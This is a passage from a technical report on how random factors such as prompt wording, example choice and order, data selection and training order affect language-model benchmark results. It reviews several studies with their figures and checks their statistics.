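The two wordings average 70 and 60, which gives a wording variance of 25. Under wording A the sets average 75 and 65, a variance of 25, and under wording B they both average 60, a variance of 0. The average of these two variances, 12.5, is the part due to the choice of set. The variances between orders are 25, 25, 100 and 0, which average 37.5. The three parts add up to 75, the variance of all eight numbers.

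Under wording B, reordering set 1 changes accuracy by 20 points, while reordering set 2 doesn't change it. The effect of order therefore depends on the other two factors, which statisticians call an interaction. The formula includes interactions in its later terms, so the order part would be 25 rather than 37.5 if order came first.

Chen and colleagues applied this formula to a test of factual knowledge with 29 kinds of question and about eleven wordings of each. The table gives variances in squared percentage points.

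| Source of variance | BERT-Base, untuned | BERT-Base, tuned | BERT-Large, untuned | BERT-Large, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example order | 1.82 | 0.66 | 2.14 | 0.61 |
| Example choice | 3.74 | 1.78 | 6.30 | 2.57 |
| Wording, one example in the prompt | 35.38 | 26.31 | 34.03 | 28.78 |
| Wording, two examples | 33.79 | 25.40 | 17.71 | 19.35 |
| Wording, five examples | 24.90 | 15.64 | 6.36 | 5.16 |

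On average, tuning reduced the variance from example order by 68%, from example choice by 56% and from wording by 19%. On a second collection of yes-or-no tasks, where Chen and colleagues used two GPT-2 models, the order variance fell by 83% and the choice variance by 40%. They suggest that the models became less sensitive because training had exposed them to many wordings, example sets and orders.

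The wording result is the weakest of the three. A 19% fall in variance is only a 10% fall in standard deviation, and in one of the six comparisons the variance rose. Wording was still the largest source of variance in the tuned models. For BERT-Large, going from one example to five in the prompt cut the untuned model's wording variance by 81%, more than tuning did.

Wordings that did badly before tuning tended to gain the most, with a correlation of −0.56 between original accuracy and gain. Some negative correlation would appear even without a real effect, because the gain is the new accuracy minus the original, and a wording that scored low by bad luck will seem to improve. The models were also small, all with fewer than a billion weights, and the formula has no term for differences between training runs.

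### Varying one factor under many settings of the others

*On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) introduces a method that covers training as well as prompting. The same three researchers wrote the survey that lists the randomness factors. They argue that studies of these factors contradict each other because the usual designs handle interactions between factors badly. One design lets every factor vary and attributes all the variation in results to the factor under study. Another fixes the other factors at a single setting, so the result depends on which setting is chosen.

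Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a factor, such as the order of the examples in a prompt, and pick N settings of it.
2. Fix all the other factors at one random setting. Run the model with each of the N settings, then record the mean and standard deviation of the N scores.
3. Repeat the second step under M random settings of the other factors.
4. Average the M standard deviations. The result is the contributed deviation, the amount by which the factor typically moves the score when nothing else changes.
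5. Take the standard deviation of the M means. The result is the mitigated deviation, which reflects the other factors.
6. Run the model another N × M times with every factor varying, and take the standard deviation of those scores as the total deviation.

The factor's importance is then

importance = (contributed deviation − mitigated deviation) / total deviation

Pecher and colleagues call a factor important if this number is above zero.

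Pecher and colleagues' clearest case is Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model, judging whether film reviews from the SST2 dataset are positive. The prompt contained four worked examples, two for each answer. They measured performance by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over the possible answers. When they fixed the other factors once and varied only the order of the examples, the standard deviation was 3.014 points. That is more than the 2.244 points they measured with everything varying, so they had evidently fixed the other factors at a setting where order mattered more than usual.

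Over 100 settings of the other factors, the deviation between orders averaged only 0.869 points, while the mitigated deviation was 1.928. The importance of order is therefore (0.869 − 1.928) / 2.244 = −0.47. For the choice of examples, it is (2.123 − 0.844) / 2.244 = 0.57. Fixing the other factors at a single setting can also hide an effect. For Zephyr-7B on the same reviews, the choice of examples seemed to contribute 0.406 points at one setting, but its contribution averaged 0.744 over many settings, compared with a total deviation of 1.043.

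A factor has an importance of zero when it moves the score about as much as all the other factors together, so a factor with negative importance can still matter a great deal. On the SST2 reviews, order contributed 8.6 points of standard deviation for Mistral-7B, but its importance was −0.16 because the other factors contributed 10.7. For the older designs, Pecher and colleagues used a more lenient rule that counted a factor as important if it contributed at least half of the total deviation. Order would have met that rule for Mistral-7B, since it contributed 8.6 points out of 13.4.

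The method also averages over interactions between factors without removing them, so it counts each interaction once for every factor involved. When Pecher and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST2, the standard deviation was 0.83 points from starting weights, 0.85 from data order, and 0.97 in total. When squared, the first two are 73% and 77% of the total variance, which add up to 150%. Chen and colleagues' formula counts each interaction only once, so its parts add up to the total. The BERT figures suggest that changing either the starting weights or the data order is almost enough to produce a completely new random result.

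The factors that determine which examples a prompt contains also overlap. For Flan-T5 on SST2, the data split, the selection of examples for labelling and the final choice of examples each seem to explain around 90% of the variance. All three can change the examples in the prompt, so these figures probably reflect largely the same effect.

### Which factors mattered

Pecher and colleagues tested four models with in-context learning and fine-tuned two small ones, BERT and RoBERTa, always with 1,000 labelled examples available. For in-context learning, the choice of examples was usually the most important factor, with an average importance of 0.25. For fine-tuning it was the data split, at 0.52, followed by the selection of labelled examples, at 0.34. The importance of order depended on the dataset.

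| Dataset (possible answers) | Flan-T5 | LLaMA-2 13B | Mistral-7B | Zephyr-7B | BERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (2) | −0.47 | −0.53 | −0.16 | −0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| CoLA (2) | −0.33 | 0.02 | −0.66 | −0.19 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| MRPC (2) | −0.79 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| AG News (4) | −0.14 | 0.04 | 0.07 | −0.40 | −0.11 | 0.20 |
| TREC (6) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.42 | −0.21 | 0.08 |
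| SNIPS (7) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.29 | −0.30 | −0.07 |
| DB-Pedia (14) | – | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.01 | −0.55 | −0.19 |

As the number of possible answers rose, order tended to matter more for in-context learning and mattered less for fine-tuning. The starting weights also lost importance for BERT, but not consistently for RoBERTa. Flan-T5 has no DB-Pedia figure because it gave the same answer to every item.

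These scores are relative, so a rise does not always mean that order had a larger effect. For Mistral-7B, the importance of order rose from −0.16 on SST2 to 0.18 on DB-Pedia even though its contribution fell from 8.6 points to 1.9, because the other factors shrank even more. For LLaMA-2, the effect of order did grow, from 1.2 points to 3.7. The datasets also differ in subject and difficulty, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the trend comes from the number of answers. An experimenter could check this by removing answer options from a single dataset.

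Pecher and colleagues used two examples per possible answer, so prompts for tasks with more possible answers also contained more examples. They therefore varied the number of examples separately. Adding examples had no consistent effect on the importance of their order, but it made the choice of examples matter less. For Zephyr-7B on SST2, the importance of that choice fell from 0.39 with two examples per answer to 0.02 with ten.

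How many examples to use may depend on which ones a user picks. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, Schoch and Ji (2025) sampled example sets, orders and numbers of examples together. They found that whether one example was better than none depended heavily on the example. When they selected examples that worked well in many orders, performance varied less with order and number but was worse than with randomly chosen examples.

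The prompt format also changed the results. Pecher and colleagues compared their main prompt, which stated the task and listed the possible answers, with three minimal formats, such as a review followed by "Sentiment?" Order mattered in many cases with the minimal formats where it had not with the main prompt. Flan-T5 was especially sensitive to the format. Mistral-7B was steadier, though less so on tasks with two possible answers. Some of Mistral's variation on SST2 may come from how it phrased its answers, since it often called a review neutral, which the scoring program counted as wrong.

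Importance scores can change with the size of the experiment, so small scores are uncertain. For Flan-T5 on SST2, the selection of labelled examples had an importance of 0.56 in the full experiment, 0.37 with 1,000 test items, and 0.00 with 500 test items and a tenth of the runs. Pecher and colleagues used 1,000 test items and 20 settings of the other factors for the larger models, so LLaMA-2's scores of 0.02 and 0.04 in the table could easily be below zero in a larger experiment.

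None of these experiments measures the randomness of instruction tuning. The four prompted models had already been instruction-tuned, so the results describe how finished models respond to different prompts. The BERT and RoBERTa results describe small classifiers trained on one task. Applying the method to instruction tuning would take a lot of compute, because ten settings of one factor under 20 settings of the others require 200 training runs. One SFT run of the 8B Tülu 3 model took 192 processor-hours, so each factor would take 38,400 processor-hours, plus the runs for the total deviation.

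### The dispute over example order

The belief that the order of the examples alone can ruin a prompt comes largely from two papers. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed four labelled film reviews to a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights and asked it to classify new ones. Reordering them could change its accuracy from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of four reviews on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. An order that worked well for one model could fail with another, and the rankings of the orders for the smallest and largest GPT-3 models tested had a correlation of only 0.05.

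Zhao and colleagues traced much of the problem to a bias towards recent answers. After two positive and then two negative examples, the model called most new reviews negative. It could often still tell good reviews from bad ones, but the cutoff between them was wrong. For one prompt, raising the cutoff from a 50% probability of "positive" to 68% would have given 94% accuracy.

They estimated this bias by replacing the new review with "N/A", for which a neutral model should give each answer 50%. The correction divides the probability of each answer to a real review by the probability of the same answer to "N/A". For example, if the model gives "positive" 61.8% for "N/A" and 60% for a real review, the review's corrected scores are 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for "positive" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "negative", so the answer changes to negative. Lu and colleagues found that this correction raised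 accuracy considerably but left a lot of variation between orders.

Pecher and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not consistently sensitive to the order of examples, even when the examples are chosen at random, and they attribute earlier findings of sensitivity to neglected interactions. Their Flan-T5 result shows that neglecting interactions can produce a misleading finding, but it does not fully explain the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues tried ten sets of examples, and Lu and colleagues tried five for most models, so neither finding depends on one unlucky set.

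Differences in models and prompts more likely explain much of the disagreement. Zhao's and Lu's teams used untuned models with bare prompts such as "Review: … Sentiment: …", while Pecher and colleagues mainly gave tuned models a full instruction with a list of answers. In-context tuning greatly reduced order variance in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and minimal prompts made order more important for Flan-T5. Size can also reduce the variance. The untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion weights averaged 93.9% on SST2 with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, although it averaged 71.2% with a standard deviation of 7.3 on a test of whether sentences are subjective. Testing the original GPT-3 models with Pecher and colleagues' method would show how much of the disagreement comes from the experimental design.

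The two sides also report different statistics. The range of 24 normally distributed scores averages 3.9 standard deviations, so the 39-point gap between best and worst that Zhao and colleagues found corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. This is still more than ten times the 0.869 points for Flan-T5, but only slightly above the 8.6 points for Mistral-7B on the same kind of review.

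More recent evidence shows that order still matters for tuned models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-5 Nano, with ten sets of examples in ten orders each. The standard deviation averaged 1.97 points between orders and 2.25 points between sets. The choice of examples had a 9% larger effect than their order on classification and a 46% larger effect on mathematics problems. All the classification tasks had at least four possible answers. Pecher and colleagues found that order was more important on such tasks, so the two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

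The method of measurement also partly explains why the standard deviations for order and selection are nearly equal. If an order suits one set of examples but not another, the effect adds to both, which brings their ratio closer to 1.

Some effects were much larger than the average of about 2 points. For the 8B Llama 3 model on DB-Pedia, the standard deviation between orders was 8.8 points. Li and colleagues raised that model's accuracy from an average of 32.6% to 63.7% by testing 128 orders on separate labelled items and keeping the best. About 250 such items were enough to find a good order for most tasks. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than a random order on another, so users would need to repeat the search for each task. *OptiSeq* (2025) reports that with only three examples, accuracy varied across the six possible orders by about 17 points in classification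 and by about 12 points when models generated sequences of software commands.

The older claim therefore still holds for some combinations of model, task and prompt. It usually does not hold when a tuned model receives a full instruction and has two possible answers, but even then, one ordering of a particular set of examples can give unusually bad results.

### How many labels four approaches need

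*Fine-Tuning, Prompting, In-Context Learning and Instruction-Tuning* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) comes closest to comparing instruction tuning with the alternatives, but it measures the total effect of chance, not the effect of each source. The researchers asked how many labelled examples a small specialised model needs to outperform a larger general one. They trained models on between ten labelled examples and a full dataset, and generally repeated each experiment many times. Each new seed changed the data split, the selection of labels, the order, the starting weights and the examples in the prompt.

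They use "instruction tuning" to mean what this report calls task-specific fine-tuning. They took models that already had general instruction tuning and trained them further on a single dataset with one fixed prompt. The results show how such a model adapts to a task, but not how a base model learns to follow instructions.

The table shows mean F1 scores and total standard deviations from their earlier experiments on randomness. The prompts contained two examples per answer, and 1,000 labelled examples were available for fine-tuning.

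| Model and approach | SST2 (sentiment) | MRPC (paraphrases) | SNIPS (user intent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, in-context learning | 78.2 ± 2.2 | 70.7 ± 1.3 | 44.3 ± 2.3 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, in-context learning | 90.5 ± 2.9 | 58.8 ± 4.7 | 59.2 ± 5.8 |
| Mistral-7B, in-context learning | 67.5 ± 13.4 | 67.4 ± 3.2 | 76.0 ± 7.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, in-context learning | 60.2 ± 1.0 | 54.7 ± 12.8 | 71.7 ± 4.1 |
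| BERT, fine-tuned | 87.4 ± 1.0 | 73.6 ± 2.9 | 97.8 ± 0.5 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 88.5 ± 1.3 | 80.4 ± 2.2 | 98.2 ± 0.6 |

On SST2, LLaMA-2 scores 3.1 points higher than BERT on average. The difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of √(2.87² + 0.97²) = 3.03 points, so if the scores are normally distributed, BERT will score higher in about 15% of single-run comparisons. On SNIPS, the gap between the fine-tuned and prompted models is too large for chance to affect the ranking much.

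To account for this, Pecher and colleagues identified two break-even points. At the first, the specialised model has the higher average score. At the second, it is better even after allowing for the variation in both models' results. The table shows the approximate number of labels that RoBERTa and BERT needed to reach each point on SST2, according to the first version of the paper.

| Competing model | RoBERTa, on average | RoBERTa, allowing for variation | BERT, on average | BERT, allowing for variation |
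|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, instruction only | 80 | 100 | 80 | 125 |
| Flan-T5, in-context learning | 100 | 225 | 125 | 225 |
| ChatGPT, instruction only | 300 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Flan-T5 tuned on SST2 | 13,000 | 18,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 |

The tuned Flan-T5 was the best general model on this task. It needed only ten labelled examples to reach its score, and more labels barely changed it. Tuning helped much less on the other two tasks, by about 2 points on MRPC and 1 point on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that the general models may have seen these datasets in earlier training. If Flan-T5 had already learned to classify such reviews, tuning on ten examples might only have needed to restore the expected answer format.

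A later version of the paper covers eight datasets and adds tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B. Small fine-tuned models needed about 100 labels on average to match general models, and two to three times as many after allowing for variation. On DB-Pedia, this increase ranged from zero when the comparison was with prompting to 500% when it was with a tuned model. On SNIPS, fine-tuning overtook in-context learning at 50 labels on average, but in-context learning varied so much that even 15,000 labels were not enough to overtake it after allowing for variation.

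In-context learning often had the largest spread. Fine-tuning had about as large a spread with few labels, but a very small one when the models trained on most of a dataset. Among the tuned general models, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B often varied more than Flan-T5. Pecher and colleagues used LoRA for the first two and full fine-tuning for Flan-T5, but the models differed similarly before this tuning, so LoRA is probably not the main reason.

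Prompting with an instruction alone had the smallest spread, largely because the prompt was fixed and decoding was deterministic, so changing the seed mainly changed the test items. People who write their own prompts also face variation from the wording, which was the largest source of variance in Chen and colleagues' tuned models.

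## Trials of which examples to train on and in what order

The choice and order of examples matter in training as well as in prompts, but training involves far more examples. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, worked with 5.8 million examples from the datasets behind Tülu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3. Nobody can try every subset of such a pool, so researchers have devised ways to score examples and train on the highest-scoring ones. These methods can be compared with training on random subsets of the same size. Using several random subsets also shows how much results vary by chance, and a scoring method has to beat them by more than that variation to be worth using.

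### Scoring by judge, difficulty and gradient

The simplest method is to have another model grade each candidate example. In *AlpaGasus* (2023), ChatGPT scores each combination of instruction, input and response from 0 to 5, and only examples above a threshold go into training.

*From Quantity to Quality* (2023) instead measures difficulty, with a copy of the model that has had a little training on the pool. The score is called IFD, for instruction-following difficulty:

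IFD = (mean loss on the response, given the instruction) / (mean loss on the response alone)

Suppose a response has a mean loss of 2.0 without the instruction. If the instruction lowers the loss to 0.6, the IFD is 0.3. If it lowers the loss only to 1.8, the IFD is 0.9, and the method ranks this example higher because the model has more to learn from it. A ratio of 1 or more means the instruction doesn't help. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) still uses IFD, discarding such examples and keeping the top tenth of the rest.

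ChatGPT rated 100 examples from each end of the IFD scale, and it judged the high-scoring ones more complex and more demanding of knowledge, but less clear. A high score can mean that the example is difficult or that the response doesn't fit the instruction, because the instruction does little to help predict the response in either case.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, select data for a particular target task, of which they need only a few examples. They use gradients. The gradient of an example's loss has one number for each trained weight, showing how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. With a learning rate of η, one simple training step on a candidate z changes the loss on a target example z′ by approximately

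−η × (gradient for z) · (gradient for z′)

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. In an invented model with two weights, let the target's gradient be (3, 4) and η be 0.01. A step on a candidate with gradient (4, 3) lowers the target's loss by about 0.24, while a step on one with gradient (−4, 3) leaves it unchanged.

Long responses tend to have small gradients, because the loss is an average over tokens. A long example with gradient (0.4, 0.3) would get a tenth of the first candidate's score, although it would change the weights in the same direction. LESS therefore uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 0.96 for both examples. It also adjusts for Adam, the usual training algorithm. It sums the scores from four checkpoints of a short LoRA run on a random 5% of the pool. Computing the gradients for about 270,000 examples took 48 hours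 on one graphics processor.

Ivison and colleagues note that the early papers on selection typically reported that 1,000 to 10,000 chosen examples outperformed a full set of 50,000 to 200,000. That comparison cannot show that the scoring helped, because a random subset might also have outperformed the full set. The LESS experiments did include random subsets. The table shows mean scores and standard deviations over three seeds, with 5% of the pool selected each time. TydiQA tests reading comprehension in nine languages, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

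| Base model | MMLU, random | MMLU, LESS | TydiQA, random | TydiQA, LESS | BBH, random | BBH, LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 46.5 ± 0.5 | 50.2 ± 0.5 | 52.7 ± 0.4 | 56.2 ± 0.7 | 38.9 ± 0.5 | 41.5 ± 0.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 53.4 ± 0.1 | 54.0 ± 0.7 | 53.0 ± 1.3 | 54.6 ± 0.3 | 47.0 ± 1.6 | 50.6 ± 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.0 ± 0.1 | 61.8 ± 0.4 | 56.9 ± 0.2 | 60.3 ± 2.4 | 54.5 ± 0.1 | 56.0 ± 1.0 |

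Xia and colleagues describe the gains as 2 to 5 points, but in these columns they run from 0.6 to 3.7. For Llama-2-7B, the gains are at least four times the standard deviation between seeds. Llama-2-13B's 0.6-point gain on MMLU is within the noise.

### Judge and difficulty scores against random subsets

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested the judge and difficulty methods and two others on LLaMA-7B, with four source datasets. They drew three random subsets for each setting. On AlpacaEval, only DEITA consistently beat random selection, and its lead shrank as the number of examples grew. DEITA combines a quality score with a check that each new example differs from those already chosen. On Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by people, IFD was the best method at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000.

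Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because Diddee and Ippolito used 300 AlpacaEval prompts, which gives a win rate near 50% a margin of error of almost 6 points either way. Their cost figures are less uncertain. Selecting from Alpaca's 52,000 examples by IFD cost about $111 in rented computing time, whereas training on all of them cost about $16.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, used much larger pools. (Tingyu Xia led this team, while Mengzhou Xia led the one that developed LESS.) They selected 10,000 examples from OpenHermes, which has over a million, and from WildChat, which has about 440,000 English conversations between users and ChatGPT. They compared one result for each of six methods with the results of five random draws. The table shows averages of their benchmark scores.

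| Model and pool | Random, mean | Random, lowest to highest | LESS | IFD | Best of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | 58.1 | 57.0 to 59.3 | 55.5 | 55.1 | 59.6 (DiverseEvol) |
| Llama3-8B, OpenHermes | 53.0 | 51.6 to 54.0 | 50.8 | 48.7 | 53.5 (DiverseEvol) |
| Qwen2-7B, WildChat | 59.2 | 58.5 to 59.6 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 60.5 (ZIP) |
| Llama3-8B, WildChat | 53.4 | 52.8 to 54.4 | 53.5 | 53.1 | 54.6 (ZIP) |

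IFD did worse than the worst random draw in three of the four settings. Xia and colleagues found that it favoured short instructions, averaging 42 tokens on OpenHermes. LESS also did badly, but they used 1,000 random examples from the pool as its target, so it was not selecting for any particular task.

DiverseEvol and ZIP both select for variety. DiverseEvol picks examples unlike those already chosen, and ZIP picks sets that a compression program can shrink least. Even if none of the six methods had any effect, the best of them would on average score 1.3 standard deviations above the mean for random selection. ZIP's lead for Qwen2-7B on WildChat is 2.7 standard deviations, so it may be real, but it comes from a single result. ZIP also took about seven days to select 50,000 examples.

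Xia and colleagues conclude that no method significantly outperforms random selection, based on tests with p-values of 0.30 or more. But the tests compared scores across benchmarks where typical results range from below 40% to above 80%, which would make a gain of a point or two almost impossible to detect. The five random draws are better evidence, and they show that most of the methods did no better than random selection or did worse.

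In a much cruder method, Xia and colleagues grouped the examples into clusters and selected by length within each one. Llama3-8B then scored 56.2 on OpenHermes and 55.5 on WildChat, above every random draw, but Qwen2-7B scored 58.2 and 58.6, no better than with random data.

### When the target task is known

Ivison and colleagues obtained a clear gain at large scale. Their preferred method, RDS+, runs the base model on each candidate example and on sample questions from the target benchmark, then selects the candidates whose internal representations are most similar to those of the questions. The table shows Llama-2-7B's average scores over seven benchmarks. For the 10,000-example columns, they selected a separate subset and trained a separate model for each benchmark, while for 326,000 examples they tested a single model on all seven.

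| Selection method | 10,000 of 200,000 | 10,000 of 5.8 million | 326,000 of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – | – |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Each random score is the mean of three runs, each with a newly drawn subset, while every other score comes from one run. Ivison and colleagues do not report the spread of the random runs in these comparisons. The 9.4-point lead with 10,000 of 5.8 million examples is too large to attribute to ordinary seed noise. The 3.4-point lead with 326,000 examples is probably also real, but more than half of it comes from GSM8K, where the score rose from 21.8 to 35.2. Balancing the random sample across sources takes almost no extra work and by itself raised the score by 3 points.

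RDS+ had an advantage in these tests, because its sample questions came from the benchmarks used to score it. Ivison and colleagues also tried selecting with questions from Arena Hard, a collection of difficult chat prompts. With Llama-2-7B this worked nearly as well, scoring 50.4. But when they selected 939,000 examples from the Tülu 3 pool for Llama 3.1 8B, the Arena Hard version scored 67.3, compared with 74.7 for balanced random data and 76.1 for ordinary RDS+. The mixture the Tülu 3 developers put together by hand scored 73.3, slightly below the balanced random data.

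Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, repeated both the selected and the random runs, training three models with different seeds for each selection method and one model on each of three random subsets. With Llama-2-7B and the Tülu 2 pool, LESS clearly led on three of five target tasks and RDS+ did best on GSM8K. The gains generally shrank as the subsets grew from 500 to 10,000 examples, until random selection often matched or outperformed popular methods. With a newer pool, Dolci Instruct, RDS+ matched or outperformed LESS, and no way of picking examples from the similarity scores was consistently better.

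Nayak and colleagues also proved an upper bound on how much the best possible selection can improve on a random subset of B examples. Its main term shrinks in proportion to B^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions used to represent each example. The bound is consistent with selection's advantage shrinking as B grows, but it explains little about how fast. With LESS's 8,192 dimensions, going from 500 to 10,000 examples would reduce the main term by only 0.04%. They point out that the data may vary along far fewer dimensions, in which case the term would shrink faster.

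These experiments suggest that selection works best when researchers can say what they are selecting for. Looking for generally good examples has been much less successful, and even targeted methods can lose their lead when the pool of examples changes. The margins between newer methods are also small. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reports a method that beat RDS+ by 1.36 and 1.54 points. The 70B Tülu 3 model's score had a standard deviation of 1.3 points between seeds, so a lead of that size is convincing only if each method is run several times.

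Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran the same test on one of their own methods. They scored their Greek reasoning examples for structure, mainly by whether the text contained self-corrections or checks of a result, and trained a model on the 15,607 highest-scoring examples. They had predicted that selection would improve the result by more than 2 points, but the model scored 69.5, compared with 69.0 for a model trained on 15,607 random examples and 69.5 for one trained on all 62,562.

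They conclude that data selection has no effect, but their experiment can't establish that. They report one score per condition, and their seed control gave a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 6.2 points. An observed gap of 0.5 points is therefore compatible with a real benefit or harm of 5 points. The control removed the evidence for their method, but only repeated runs could show that the method has no effect.

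### Patterns across a thousand models

Most selection studies use only a few base models, so it is hard to tell whether data that suit one model will suit another. For *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025), Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of roughly 7 billion weights. They trained on 1,000 or 20,000 randomly chosen examples from each of ten datasets, and report mainly on ten of the base models.

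The perplexity of the training data under the base model was the best predictor of improvement, and datasets with lower perplexity tended to produce larger gains. Perplexity is e raised to the mean loss per token, so a perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Example length correlated only modestly with the gains, and topic similarity between the training data and the test was a weaker predictor than perplexity.

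The comparison covers ten datasets, three of them drawn from FLAN, so a few unusual datasets could account for much of the pattern. It also doesn't show that developers should pick the lowest-perplexity examples from a pool. Ivison and colleagues found that the highest-loss examples were a very poor choice and that mid-range examples also did worse than random ones, but they did not test the lowest-loss ones.

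Several effects held for most base models. Alpaca and UltraChat, two general datasets, usually improved scores, while the FLAN data lowered them on most tasks. Mathematics data helped with mathematics, and Magicoder, a coding dataset, helped with coding and a wider range of other tasks. Training on English alone also improved MMLU scores in Japanese and Chinese. Models trained on 20,000 examples were not consistently more accurate than those trained on 1,000. LIMA's curated examples did not improve scores substantially more than Alpaca and UltraChat did.

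Other effects depended on the base model. Some models improved with almost any dataset, while others hardly improved at all. Two datasets could also have similar effects on one model but conflicting effects on another. Harada and colleagues therefore recommend choosing data separately for each model.

Harada and colleagues varied the model, dataset, sample size, training method and number of passes over the data, but do not list the seed among the conditions they varied. Their general patterns are more secure than the exceptions, because testing a dataset on ten separately trained models is somewhat like repeating the experiment. If a dataset helps one model but not another, the difference may come from the models or from chance variation between runs.

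### Shuffling, curricula and stages

Developers normally shuffle their training mixture and have no reason to prefer one shuffle to another, so the effect of shuffling is part of the run-to-run variance. They can instead choose an order deliberately, as part of the recipe, and use it again. They may put easy examples before hard ones, which is called a curriculum, or train on one kind of data first and another kind later, which is called staged training.

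A fair test of a curriculum compares several runs of it with several shuffles of the same examples, since a single shuffle might be unusually bad. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, so the last examples change the weights less than earlier ones. If the rate falls steadily to zero, an example three quarters of the way through counts half as much as one at the midpoint. Putting the hard examples last therefore also reduces their influence, and researchers have to separate that effect from any benefit of learning the easy ones first.

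The case for staged training is that different abilities need different amounts of data. *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data* (2023) found that mathematics and coding kept improving with more examples, while general abilities levelled off after about a thousand. Mixing the three kinds of data helped when examples were scarce, but the abilities could interfere with each other when data was plentiful. The amount of each kind mattered more than the ratio between them. The paper proposes a two-stage schedule, Dual-stage Mixed Fine-tuning, to learn abilities that develop at different rates.

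Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared mixed and staged training. Half of their data was questions with written-out reasoning, and the other half was ordinary instructions with direct answers. One-phase training used both halves together. Two-phase training used the reasoning half first, then both halves together. A third recipe used only the reasoning half.

| Recipe | Mean score | Empty reasoning when asked to reason | Answers without the requested final line |
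|---|---|---|---|
| One phase | 66.1 | 23.6% | 12% |
| Two phases | 66.7 | 0 to 1.3% | 33 to 40% |
| Reasoning data only | 73.6 | 0% | 2 to 12% |

Training order made almost no difference to accuracy but changed how the models behaved. After one-phase training, the models often skipped their reasoning even when asked for it. Two-phase training nearly eliminated this problem, but the models ignored the requested answer format about three times as often.

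The six models trained only on reasoning data scored 6.9 points higher on average than the nine trained in two phases. Across all 54 pairs of one model from each group, the reasoning-only model scored higher in 52. The gap is mainly an effect of adding the direct-answer examples, and the experiment cannot show whether adding them in a different order would have avoided the loss.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a permutation test to check whether chance could explain this. If the recipe made no difference, any six of the 15 scores were equally likely to be the reasoning-only group's. There are 5,005 ways to choose six scores from 15, and the p-value of 0.0008 means that about four of them give a difference as large as the observed one.

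Seed noise had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. With one run of each recipe, the difference between them would have had a standard deviation of 4.4 × √2 = 6.2 points, and a difference of 6.9 points would have been only 1.1 times that. With groups of six and nine runs, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 4.4 × √(1/6 + 1/9) = 2.3 points, and 6.9 is three times that.

Repetition cannot correct for other differences between the groups, however. The 15 models came from the project's earlier work, during which the researchers revised the dataset, and the versions were not spread evenly over the two recipes. When the researchers compared only models trained on the same version, just 16 rearrangements remained, and the real one ranked second, for a p-value of 0.125. Even ranking first would have given 0.0625, so this stricter test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.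 The 15 models were also all versions of Qwen. With OpenAI's open model, the two-phase recipe scored higher, 68.1 to 62.5, but that comparison had only one run of each recipe.

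## Tests with reworded instructions

Repeating a training run is expensive, but rewording an instruction and testing the same model again is easy. Some teams have tried about 200 wordings of a single task.

Suppose a researcher writes K versions of an instruction that all ask for the same thing and scores one fixed model with each. If the scores are M₁, M₂, …, M_K and their mean is M̄, the model's instruction sensitivity is the standard deviation

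S = √( [(M₁ − M̄)² + (M₂ − M̄)² + … + (M_K − M̄)²] / (K − 1) )

Scores of 60, 70 and 80 give a sensitivity of 10. This value depends on which wordings the researcher chose, so two studies' values are comparable only if the wordings within each study differ to a similar degree.

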